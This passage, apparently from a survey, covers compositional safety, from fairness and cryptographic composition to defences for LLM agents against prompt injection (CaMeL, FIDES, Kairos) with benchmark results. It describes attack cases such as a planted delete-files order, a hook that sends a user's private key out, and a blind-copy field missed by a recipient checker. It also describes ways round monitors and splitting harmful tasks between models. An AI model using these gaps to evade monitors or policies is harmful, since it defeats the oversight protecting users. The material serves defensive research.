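Such properties are also awkward to prove one component at a time. *Hyper Hoare Logic* (2023) considers a program with this weaker kind of secrecy followed by one that satisfies strict noninterference. The core rules of its logic can't combine the two proofs, because the first program does not guarantee everything the second one's proof assumes. To use those rules, one must first prove something more precise about each program. Incer and colleagues extend contracts to secrecy by letting both the assumption and the guarantee describe whole sets of runs.

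Differential privacy also compares runs, since it limits how much the results can change if one record is different. It composes because its definition allows that limit to grow as parts are combined, which a comparison with a fixed limit does not.

### Fair advertisers and unfair advertising

Fairness is a comparison of this sort. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, study classifiers, which are programs that answer yes or no for each person, sometimes at random. Let $p_u$ be the probability that person $u$ gets a yes, and let $D(u,v)$ measure, from 0 to 1, how much $u$ and $v$ differ in ways that matter for the task. The classifier is individually fair if

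$$|p_u - p_v| \le D(u,v) \qquad \text{for every } u \text{ and } v.$$

Two people who are equally qualified for a job, for example, must have the same chance of seeing an advertisement for it.

Suppose an employer and a grocery service compete for one advertising space on a web page. The employer bids with probability 0.8 for each of two equally qualified people. The grocery service bids with probability 0.9 for one of them, a new parent, and with probability 0.2 for the other, which is fair because their shopping needs differ. If the grocery service wins whenever both bid, the new parent sees the job advertisement with probability $0.1\times0.8 = 0.08$ and the other person with probability $0.8\times0.8 = 0.64$. Each advertiser is fair on its own, but together they make the new parent one-eighth as likely as the other person to see the job.

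The grocery service's preferences affect who sees the job advertisement. Dwork and Ilvento prove that this can happen for any two tasks whose measures of difference are not trivial, whatever rule decides which advertiser wins. They also cite real cases, including Lambrecht and Tucker's study, in which advertisers' demand for certain groups' attention led to uneven delivery of advertisements meant to be gender-neutral.

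When one advertiser always wins, the gap in the other's results is at most $D_{\text{jobs}}(u,v) + D_{\text{groceries}}(u,v)$. The differences add, much as privacy losses do. But the standard for job advertisements allows a gap of only $D_{\text{jobs}}(u,v)$. This is zero for two equally qualified people, so any gap the grocery service causes between them violates the standard.

Dwork and Ilvento's solution is to choose an advertiser at random, then run only that advertiser's classifier. With a fair coin, each person sees the job advertisement with probability 0.4. The advertisers don't have to cooperate or change their classifiers, but the advertising space stays empty more often. The chance of seeing either advertisement falls from 98% to 85% for the new parent and from 84% to 50% for the other person.

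Fair decisions about the same task can also combine unfairly. Suppose one student has a 10% chance of admission at each college and another has a 20% chance, and their qualifications differ by 0.1. Each college is fair because the students' chances differ by the same amount as their qualifications. If both students apply to five colleges that decide independently, their chances of at least one offer are about 41% and 67%, a gap of 26 percentage points. With 50 colleges the gap nearly disappears, because both students are almost certain to get in somewhere.

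Dwork and Ilvento also found that adding a fair college to a fair group of colleges keeps the system fair if every applicant has at least a 50% chance of an offer from the group and at least a 50% chance of one from the new college. A difference in how the new college treats two applicants matters only if the group rejects them, which happens at most half the time. Likewise, a difference in how the group treats them matters only if the new college rejects them, which also happens at most half the time. The total gap is therefore at most $\tfrac12 D + \tfrac12 D = D$.

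Tests that compare group averages can mislead when decisions are combined. Suppose everyone in one group has a 75% chance of a yes, while half of a second group has a 50% chance and the other half is certain to get one. Both groups average 75%. After two independent attempts, the average chance of at least one yes is 93.75% in the first group and 87.5% in the second, so a test for equal averages now fails. Yet no two people's chances have moved further apart, and the gap between the second group's halves has shrunk from 50 percentage points to 25.

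Passing a group test can also hide a problem within the group. If grocery advertisers outbid an employer for mothers, the employer may notice that it reaches too few women and raise its bids for all women. It may then reach enough women overall but still miss the mothers. If the employer isn't allowed to record who is a parent, it can't see the gap. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing components without understanding the whole system can't reliably show whether the system is fair.

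### Security in any surroundings

A chess novice who plays two grandmasters at once can guarantee winning one game or drawing both. The novice plays White against one and Black against the other, and copies each one's moves to the other board. Cryptographic protocols, which are rules for exchanging messages securely, can fail in the same way when an attacker takes part in two at once and copies messages between them.

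*Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2001) takes a protocol's surroundings into account when defining security. It starts from an ideal process in which everyone gives their input to a perfectly trustworthy party, who returns only the proper results. In a sealed-bid auction, for example, this party would collect the bids and announce only the winner. A real protocol is secure if an attacker can do no more damage to it than to the ideal process.

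To make this precise, Canetti adds an environment, a program that represents everything else on the network. It chooses the inputs, reads the outputs and exchanges information with the attacker throughout. For every attacker on the real protocol, there must be an attacker on the ideal process such that no environment can tell the two situations apart, except with negligible probability. In a comparable older definition, the environment acted only before and after the protocol ran. Canetti notes that some natural protocols meet that definition but become insecure when just two copies run together.

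The composition theorem allows a designer to replace the ideal process with the real protocol inside any larger system. If some environment could detect the replacement, that environment and the rest of the larger system would together form a bigger environment that could distinguish the protocol alone from the ideal process. The definition rules this out, so no environment can detect the replacement, and designers don't need to know what else will run on the network.

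Few protocols meet such a strict definition without outside help. *On the Limitations of Universally Composable Two-Party Computation Without Set-Up Assumptions* (Canetti, Kushilevitz and Lindell, 2005) studies two parties who compute a result from their private inputs, when either party may cheat. If the result involves no randomness, a universally composable protocol can exist only if each party could choose an input that makes the result reveal the other's entire input. So two millionaires who want to learn only which of them is richer can't do so this securely without outside help.

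The proof relies on the definition's requirement that the ideal attacker be able to imitate a cheating party in the ideal process. To do this, the attacker must be able to work out the cheating party's input from that party's messages. Without special equipment or trusted help, the ideal attacker has no advantage over an ordinary participant, so a real cheat could run the same program to work out an honest party's input.

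Key exchange, secure messaging and digital signatures remain possible without special set-up. Almost any other task is possible if most participants are honest, or if a trusted source publishes a random string that everyone can rely on. For commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope, *Composability in quantum cryptography* (2010) also lists tamper-proof hardware and a trusted system for public keys as options.

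*A Quantum Money Solution to the Blockchain Scalability Problem* (2020) points out that two universally composable protocols can undermine each other if both rely on the same global set-up. Canetti's basic theorem doesn't cover that case, which requires an extended definition of universal composability.

### Keeping components apart

If components can't influence each other and share nothing, each behaves in the system exactly as it does alone. Every combination of their separate runs is possible, so the system preserves even secrecy. *Expressing Security Properties Using Selective Interleaving Functions* describes a property called separability, which requires a system's confidential and public activity to be completely independent. The paper calls such a system secure under any reasonable definition but unrealistic to expect in practice. Components usually have to exchange something to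 be useful.

Weaker isolation can still make proofs easier. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) combines guarantees for software modules that AI agents use. It proves these guarantees for certain reference runs and relies on isolation to extend them to any agent. If a payment provider changes its access rules, an engineer can trace which proofs depended on the old rules. Modules that share resources need more general forms of composition.

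Components can share a resource without exchanging messages. The two valves never communicated, but they filled the same tank. A program may be able to detect how busy another program on the same computer is by measuring how slowly its own work runs. People can also connect components that designers kept separate, for example by splitting a harmful task between two unconnected models.

### Combining evidence about AI components

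Most AI components come with test scores instead of proofs. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, AAAI 2026) proposes a calculus for combining such evidence automatically. Each piece of evidence becomes a standard record that lists the property measured, the method, the result, the test conditions and a digital fingerprint of the component tested. If the component changes, the fingerprint no longer matches.

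The calculus has three operations. Propagation determines how a claim changes when a component changes. For example, the claim that a dataset contains no personal information is yes-or-no, but a model can memorise its training data, so the claim about the model becomes a measured score. Aggregation combines claims about several components into one. Dependency makes one claim valid only if others are; for instance, a chatbot counts as truthful only if its documents are accurate and its search finds the right ones.

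Zhao illustrates the calculus with a chatbot that answers from a collection of documents. The original 8,000 documents are 95% accurate, and 2,000 new ones are 80% accurate. The propagation rule for this update weights each accuracy by the number of documents, which gives

$$\frac{0.95\times 8{,}000 + 0.80\times 2{,}000}{10{,}000} = 0.92 .$$

In the example, the chatbot's error rate later rises from 2% to 5%. This exceeds both the 3% limit that triggers an alert and the 4% limit that makes the software restore the previous version.

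The average is correct for the documents, because the numbers of accurate documents add up, but it doesn't measure the accuracy of the chatbot's answers. If every user asks about subjects covered by the new documents, the chatbot may be working from material that is only 80% accurate.

Zhao also suggests taking the lowest robustness score among models that vote as a conservative estimate, but the group can score lower than any of its members. Suppose three models answer ten questions. All three are right on four questions. On each of the other six, two models are wrong, and each pair is wrong together twice, so each model makes four mistakes. Each model scores 60%, but the majority is right only 40% of the time. The minimum is a safe estimate only with further assumptions about how the models' errors overlap.

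Zhao does not prove that the rules preserve safety, and presents the chatbot as an illustration, not a test of the method. The calculus helps track which claims depend on which evidence, and after a change, it can recheck just the affected claims. Whether a combined claim is true still depends on the rule engineers choose. For matters that are hard to measure, such as whether a system's values are acceptable, Zhao proposes adding signed reviews by human experts.

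The table shows which combinations each condition covers and what someone has to check before relying on it.

| Condition | Combinations it covers | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Convex safe set | Averaging commands, or the occupancy measures of policies | The set is convex in the quantity averaged, and all components are safe by the same standard |
| Shared invariant | Handovers in any order | Every component preserves the same safe set, and no two interfere by acting at once |
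| Contracts | Chains and loops of components | The other components' guarantees and the outside surroundings satisfy every assumption; in a loop, each guarantee outlasts its assumption by a step |
| Additive budget | Repeated analyses of the same data, and steps that each carry some risk | Each cost is valid in the system where the component runs, and one account covers them all |
| Restrictiveness | Connected systems that handle secrets, including loops | Each system can hide any confidential input by changing only what it does later |
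| Universal composability | Cryptographic protocols running alongside any others | The protocol matches its ideal process in every environment, and any set-up is trustworthy and not shared in ways the proof leaves out |
| Isolation | Components running side by side | They exchange no information and share no resource or limit that matters for safety |

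## How can a system built from language models be designed and tested as a whole?

Most conditions in the table require an exact statement of what each component will do. Nobody can write one for a language model, but engineers can write one for the ordinary code around it, such as Baheri and Wei's filter, whose guarantee didn't depend on the model behind it.

Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, distinguish two properties a designer might want. Confinement means that an agent can affect the outside world only through a monitor, which can block any action. Authorization means that the monitor lets the right actions through. Confinement can hold even if an attacker fully controls the model. Authorization depends on rules that people write and on guesses about what the user wanted, so Hempel and colleagues measure it rather than guarantee it.

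### A plan that never sees the attacker's text

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, protects agents against prompt injection. It uses Willison's idea of having one language model make the plan and another read the untrusted text. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that restricting an agent's permissions doesn't stop prompt injection if the agent may still send email.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give an example in which an agent has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him about a meeting:

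1. The planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends him the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line and makes every tool call itself.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter gives the channel's messages to a second model, which has no tools and has to return an email address.
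4. The interpreter stores the address with tags that record where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before sending the message, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the call, its inputs and their tags, and then allows or refuses it.

Suppose an attacker has posted a false address for Bob in the channel, along with an order to delete all files. The second model may treat the address as real and the order as an instruction. No files are deleted, because the plan contains no deletion and the second model can't call tools. But the false address still reaches the step that sends the message. CaMeL needs the tags so that a policy accepting only recipients from trusted sources can block the message.

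The same policy also stops the message when the address is genuine, because the genuine address comes from the same channel. Hempel and colleagues measured how much such caution costs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attacks. They ran GPT-4.1 with several defences, including Progent, which limits tool calls using rules that a language model derives from the task, and their own system, Kairos:

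| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% |

CaMeL stopped almost every attack but completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar result for an adapted version of CaMeL, which allowed no successful attacks and completed 29 of 97 tasks. These measurements contradict the earlier claim in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) that CaMeL keeps task performance comparable.

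Some of the loss comes from poor planning, not from the policies. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, it completed 49 of the 97 tasks. In 22 of the other 48, the plan passed the checks but didn't do what the user wanted, so a stronger planner might recover some of those tasks. CaMeL also sets its plan before the agent reads anything, so it doesn't suit tasks where the next step depends on what a document says. Hempel and colleagues left it out of a second benchmark with open-ended tasks for that reason.

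### Labels that travel with the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets an agent change its plan as it learns more. FIDES labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and lists who may read it. Data made from several sources gets the strictest combination of their labels. If Ann, Ben and Cleo may read one file, and Ben, Cleo and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cleo may read a summary of both. The summary is untrusted if either file is untrusted.

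Ordinary code then enforces two rules. The agent may take a consequential action, such as paying a bill, only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision. It may send data only to people the label lists as readers.

Under these rules, an agent that reads one untrusted email can do very little afterwards, because all its later decisions might reflect the email's contents. FIDES therefore hides the email in a named variable, which the agent can pass on without reading. If the agent needs to know whether the email contains a meeting request, a second model without tools reads it and returns only yes or no. An attacker might still change that answer, but can't fit a new command into it.

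With no checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent running GPT-4o. With the checks on, none succeeded against the basic agent or FIDES, after Costa and colleagues set aside cases that the benchmark had misjudged. The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks completed in each part of AgentDojo:

| Tasks | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
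| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Workplace chat | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

FIDES recovered part of the loss on every type of task except travel. The rules let most travel tools run even after the agent had read untrusted text, so hiding the text brought little benefit. GPT-4o also often mishandled the variables. With o1, a model better at reasoning, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

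Comparing these figures with those for an unchecked agent overstates the downside of the checks, because many real agents ask a person before every consequential action. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, counted the tasks that agents finished without asking anyone. With o3-mini, an agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24.3% of tasks without asking, and FIDES finished 50.1%. Their own agent, Prudentia, which has access to the rules while it plans, finished 59.1%.

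Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a document. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving each task. But this makes the whole email trusted, so a user who skims it and misses a planted command is no longer protected from that command.

Sensitivity labels cause more trouble in teams of agents, because an agent that has seen sensitive data stays marked as sensitive, and so does everything it passes on. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this without any language models, by counting how many tool calls were labelled sensitive. In tasks with 20 calls, four of them sensitive, they divided the work among five agents. Sending all messages through a central orchestrator raised the share of labelled calls by about 5 percentage points compared with direct links,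 because the orchestrator collected labels and spread them to agents that didn't need the data.

Linking every agent directly to every other avoids this, but gives engineers more links to monitor. Five agents have 10 links, and twenty have 190. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents also helped. No arrangement stopped the labels from spreading, so a practical system needs a safe way to remove them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests labels that estimate how much sensitive information an output contains, instead of just marking it as sensitive or not.

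### Waiting to see what an action does

Sometimes nobody can tell whether an action is harmful until later. Hempel and colleagues describe a coding agent that follows an online guide to set up a project. One step is to install a hook, a script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of the code. This hook sends the user's private key to an attacker, but refusing all hooks would disrupt ordinary work because many legitimate projects use them.

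Kairos runs the agent inside a virtual machine and holds doubtful actions there before they can take effect outside it. It writes file changes to a temporary copy and delays outgoing requests whose replies the agent doesn't need. The agent carries on as if they had gone through. In the example, the agent saves its code, the hook tries to send the key, and a fixed policy refuses the request. A second language model, which decides the doubtful cases, discards the hook because of that attempt, before the hook reaches the user's files.

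When Hempel and colleagues turned this second model off and had the system refuse every doubtful action, the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks, and about as many attacks succeeded as before. The second model therefore made the agent far more useful with no measurable loss of security, but it can still make mistakes. In a test with GPT-4o-mini, an attacker who kept rewriting failed attacks succeeded 8.8% of the time in tasks where the user had told the agent to follow instructions in a document. These tests used simulated tools, so they evaluated Kairos's decisions but not the strength of its virtual machine.

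### What the rules leave out

A guarantee of this kind depends on the rules behind it. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested a program that checks where an agent sends things, and only 3 of 576 attacks got past it. But the program looked for fields with names such as "recipient" and "to", while the benchmark's email tool used "recipients", "cc" and "bcc", so it would have missed an attacker's address in a blind copy. *SPA* (2026) notes that detailed policies for individual tools can express more than simple labels, but the guarantee then depends on every policy being correct and complete.

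A low attack success rate also doesn't show that a system's policies stopped the attacks. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), CaMeL and a rival system resisted all 105 attacks in one part of AgentDojo even with their policies turned off. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tests permission limits more directly. It assumes the attacker has already taken over the model, so the test inserts the malicious tool call directly and checks whether the limits stop it.

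Rules about single calls can miss requirements that cover a whole run. Nikolaou and colleagues consider an agent that handles security alerts and has to resolve or escalate every ticket it opens. The agent breaks this requirement by leaving out a call, so checking each call it makes can't catch the failure. Their system, CaMeLoT, converts CaMeL's plan into a simplified model of every path the program could take and checks those paths before anything runs. It caught all seven unsafe plans in one test, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose the plans to show what checks on single calls miss, so the result doesn't measure how common such failures are.

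Some harmful behaviour breaks no permission. The agents that accepted forged records when they delegated a search only read files and answered questions, as they were supposed to. Costa and colleagues note that a malicious email can make the second model return an empty summary. Hempel and colleagues exclude harm that an agent does through the text of its answer alone, and Kolluri and colleagues exclude hallucinations, misunderstood tasks and jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get around the model's safety training.

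An agent can also leak a secret through its choice of actions. If it books a meeting room only when a confidential file mentions a merger, anyone who sees the booking can learn about the merger, even though the booking contains no confidential data. Costa and colleagues decided not to block such leaks, because blocking them would leave the agent able to do almost nothing in public after reading anything secret.

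*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this field according to where separation first breaks down. An agent has boundaries with its user, its tools, the actions it executes, other agents and the outside world. Each boundary has a contract that limits how much trust, authority, capability and stored information may cross it. A poisoned web page first breaks the boundary with the outside world, even if the damage happens later, when another agent acts on the page's content.

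Jing and colleagues found fairly mature tests for attacks that come from users or outside content. Work is less systematic on execution, communication between agents, and recovery after an attack reaches shared memory. Many benchmarks still test one boundary at a time, although serious failures often cross several.

### Did the combination cause the failure?

When a team of agents fails, a single agent might have failed in the same way. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 197 works on the security of such teams and found that researchers often don't check. They distinguish four ways in which a failure can relate to the interaction between agents. Suppose an attack succeeds in 30% of a team's runs. The last column shows what might happen without the interaction:

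| Failure | Role of the interaction | Success rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | It makes little difference | About 30% |
| Amplified | It makes the failure more likely or more harmful | Lower, such as 10% |
| Created by composition | The failure needs it | 0% |
| Defined only for groups | The failure is a relation between agents, such as collusion | The question has no meaning |

To tell the first three apart, researchers remove the interaction and run the attack again. The single agent should have the same tools, information and number of attempts as the team, or those might explain any difference in results. Yang and colleagues cite as an example a study of prompts that become harmful only in combination, which tested each fragment alone and then all of them together. Delegation amplified the danger from the archivist's note by this test, because the note had fooled Claude Code's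 orchestrator only once when the orchestrator searched alone.

Collusion takes more than one agent, so researchers studying it have to test the agents together and change something about how they interact. For example, they might cut one communication channel and check whether the agents still coordinate.

Yang and colleagues then audited 44 works that evaluate the security of agent teams. Twenty-one studied inherited or amplified failures, but only six of those compared the team with a single agent. Thirty-six, including some of the same works, studied failures for which a single agent offers no useful comparison, and only 12 of those varied the relation in question. Most of the others showed that an attack works on a team but not that the team made it worse.

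Thirteen of the works also calculated an attack success rate, but they didn't all count the same thing. For example, if an attack has an independent 10% chance of fooling each of ten agents, its success rate is 10% when counted per agent, but 65% when counted as the share of runs in which it fools at least one agent. Twenty works recorded everything the agents did, but only one of them mapped which events depended on which others.

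In 42 of the 44 works, no agent joined during a run, and the other two allowed only limited additions under a single administrator. These works therefore provide little evidence about open networks, where unfamiliar agents come and go.

### Twenty components and a million systems

Users connect and disconnect tools, and monitors sometimes stop working, so one product may run with many combinations of components. With $n$ optional components, there are $2^n$ combinations, or 1,048,576 for twenty components. In Spera's model, testing the system with all components present would be enough, because extra capabilities never make a team safer. But if one component is a filter, the full system may pass while a version without the filter fails.

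Testing every pair of components takes far fewer tests than testing every combination. Suppose each pair must be tested with both on, both off, and each on alone. Eight tests are enough for 20 components. We assign each component a different group of four tests, always including the first, and switch it on only in those tests. Any two components are then both on in the first test. Because their groups differ but are the same size, each component is also on in some test where the other is off. The two groups share at least one test, so together they cover at most seven, leaving at least one test with both components off. There are 35 such groups, so the same eight tests could cover up to 35 components.

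Tests that cover every pair of components can miss failures that depend on three. Suppose two tools are dangerous together only when a certain filter is off. If one tool is on in tests 1, 2, 3 and 4, the other in tests 1, 2, 5 and 6, and the filter in tests 1, 2, 7 and 8, then the filter is on whenever both tools are. All eight tests pass, and the danger appears only when the filter stops working while both tools are on. Engineers can add tests that cover every group of three, but these could still miss a failure that depends on four.

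Language models also behave differently from run to run, so an engineer needs 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1% of runs. Running each of the eight tests 299 times takes 2,392 runs, and testing every combination 299 times takes about 314 million. Even then, the tests would cover only the tasks the engineer chose, and an attacker will look for others.

Testing components alone is still worthwhile. A supplier can test a component once and share the results with everyone who uses it, and when one component changes, the tests of the others remain valid. If a component fails its own test, engineers also know where to look, which may be unclear after a failure in a system with 20 parts.

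Checking components separately reveals many faults, including, by definition, inherited failures. Testing Haiku 4.5 alone showed that forged records could fool it. An engineer could have found the missing "bcc" field by comparing the checking program with the description of the email tool, without running a model. Testing is also most conclusive for ordinary code, such as CaMeL's interpreter, on which the guarantees depend.

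### Who has to test the whole system

The recitals of the European Union's AI Act (2024) treat a model as a component that becomes an AI system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. The Act requires a company that provides a general-purpose model to document the model's capabilities and limitations for the companies that build it into their systems. If the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, including by simulating attacks, and reduce that risk.

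The provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, is responsible for the finished product. The provider's duties include managing risks, testing the system, keeping records and making human oversight possible. Hempel and colleagues argue that a monitor like Kairos helps with record-keeping and oversight, because it records every action and gives a person the chance to stop one, but they add that compliance depends on the deployment as a whole. The Act also generally requires the provider and its component suppliers to agree in writing on what information and technical help the suppliers must give.

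The duties for model providers took effect in August 2025. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date. An ordinary email or coding assistant usually isn't high-risk, so the duty to test the finished product doesn't cover it. When users connect tools from several suppliers themselves, no single company has built the combination.

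AI developers' own safety frameworks also focus on individual models. The 2025 versions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and require stronger safeguards when a model reaches them. Developers may give a model tools when testing whether it has reached a threshold, but a threshold for one company's model doesn't cover a harmful task that someone splits between models from two companies.
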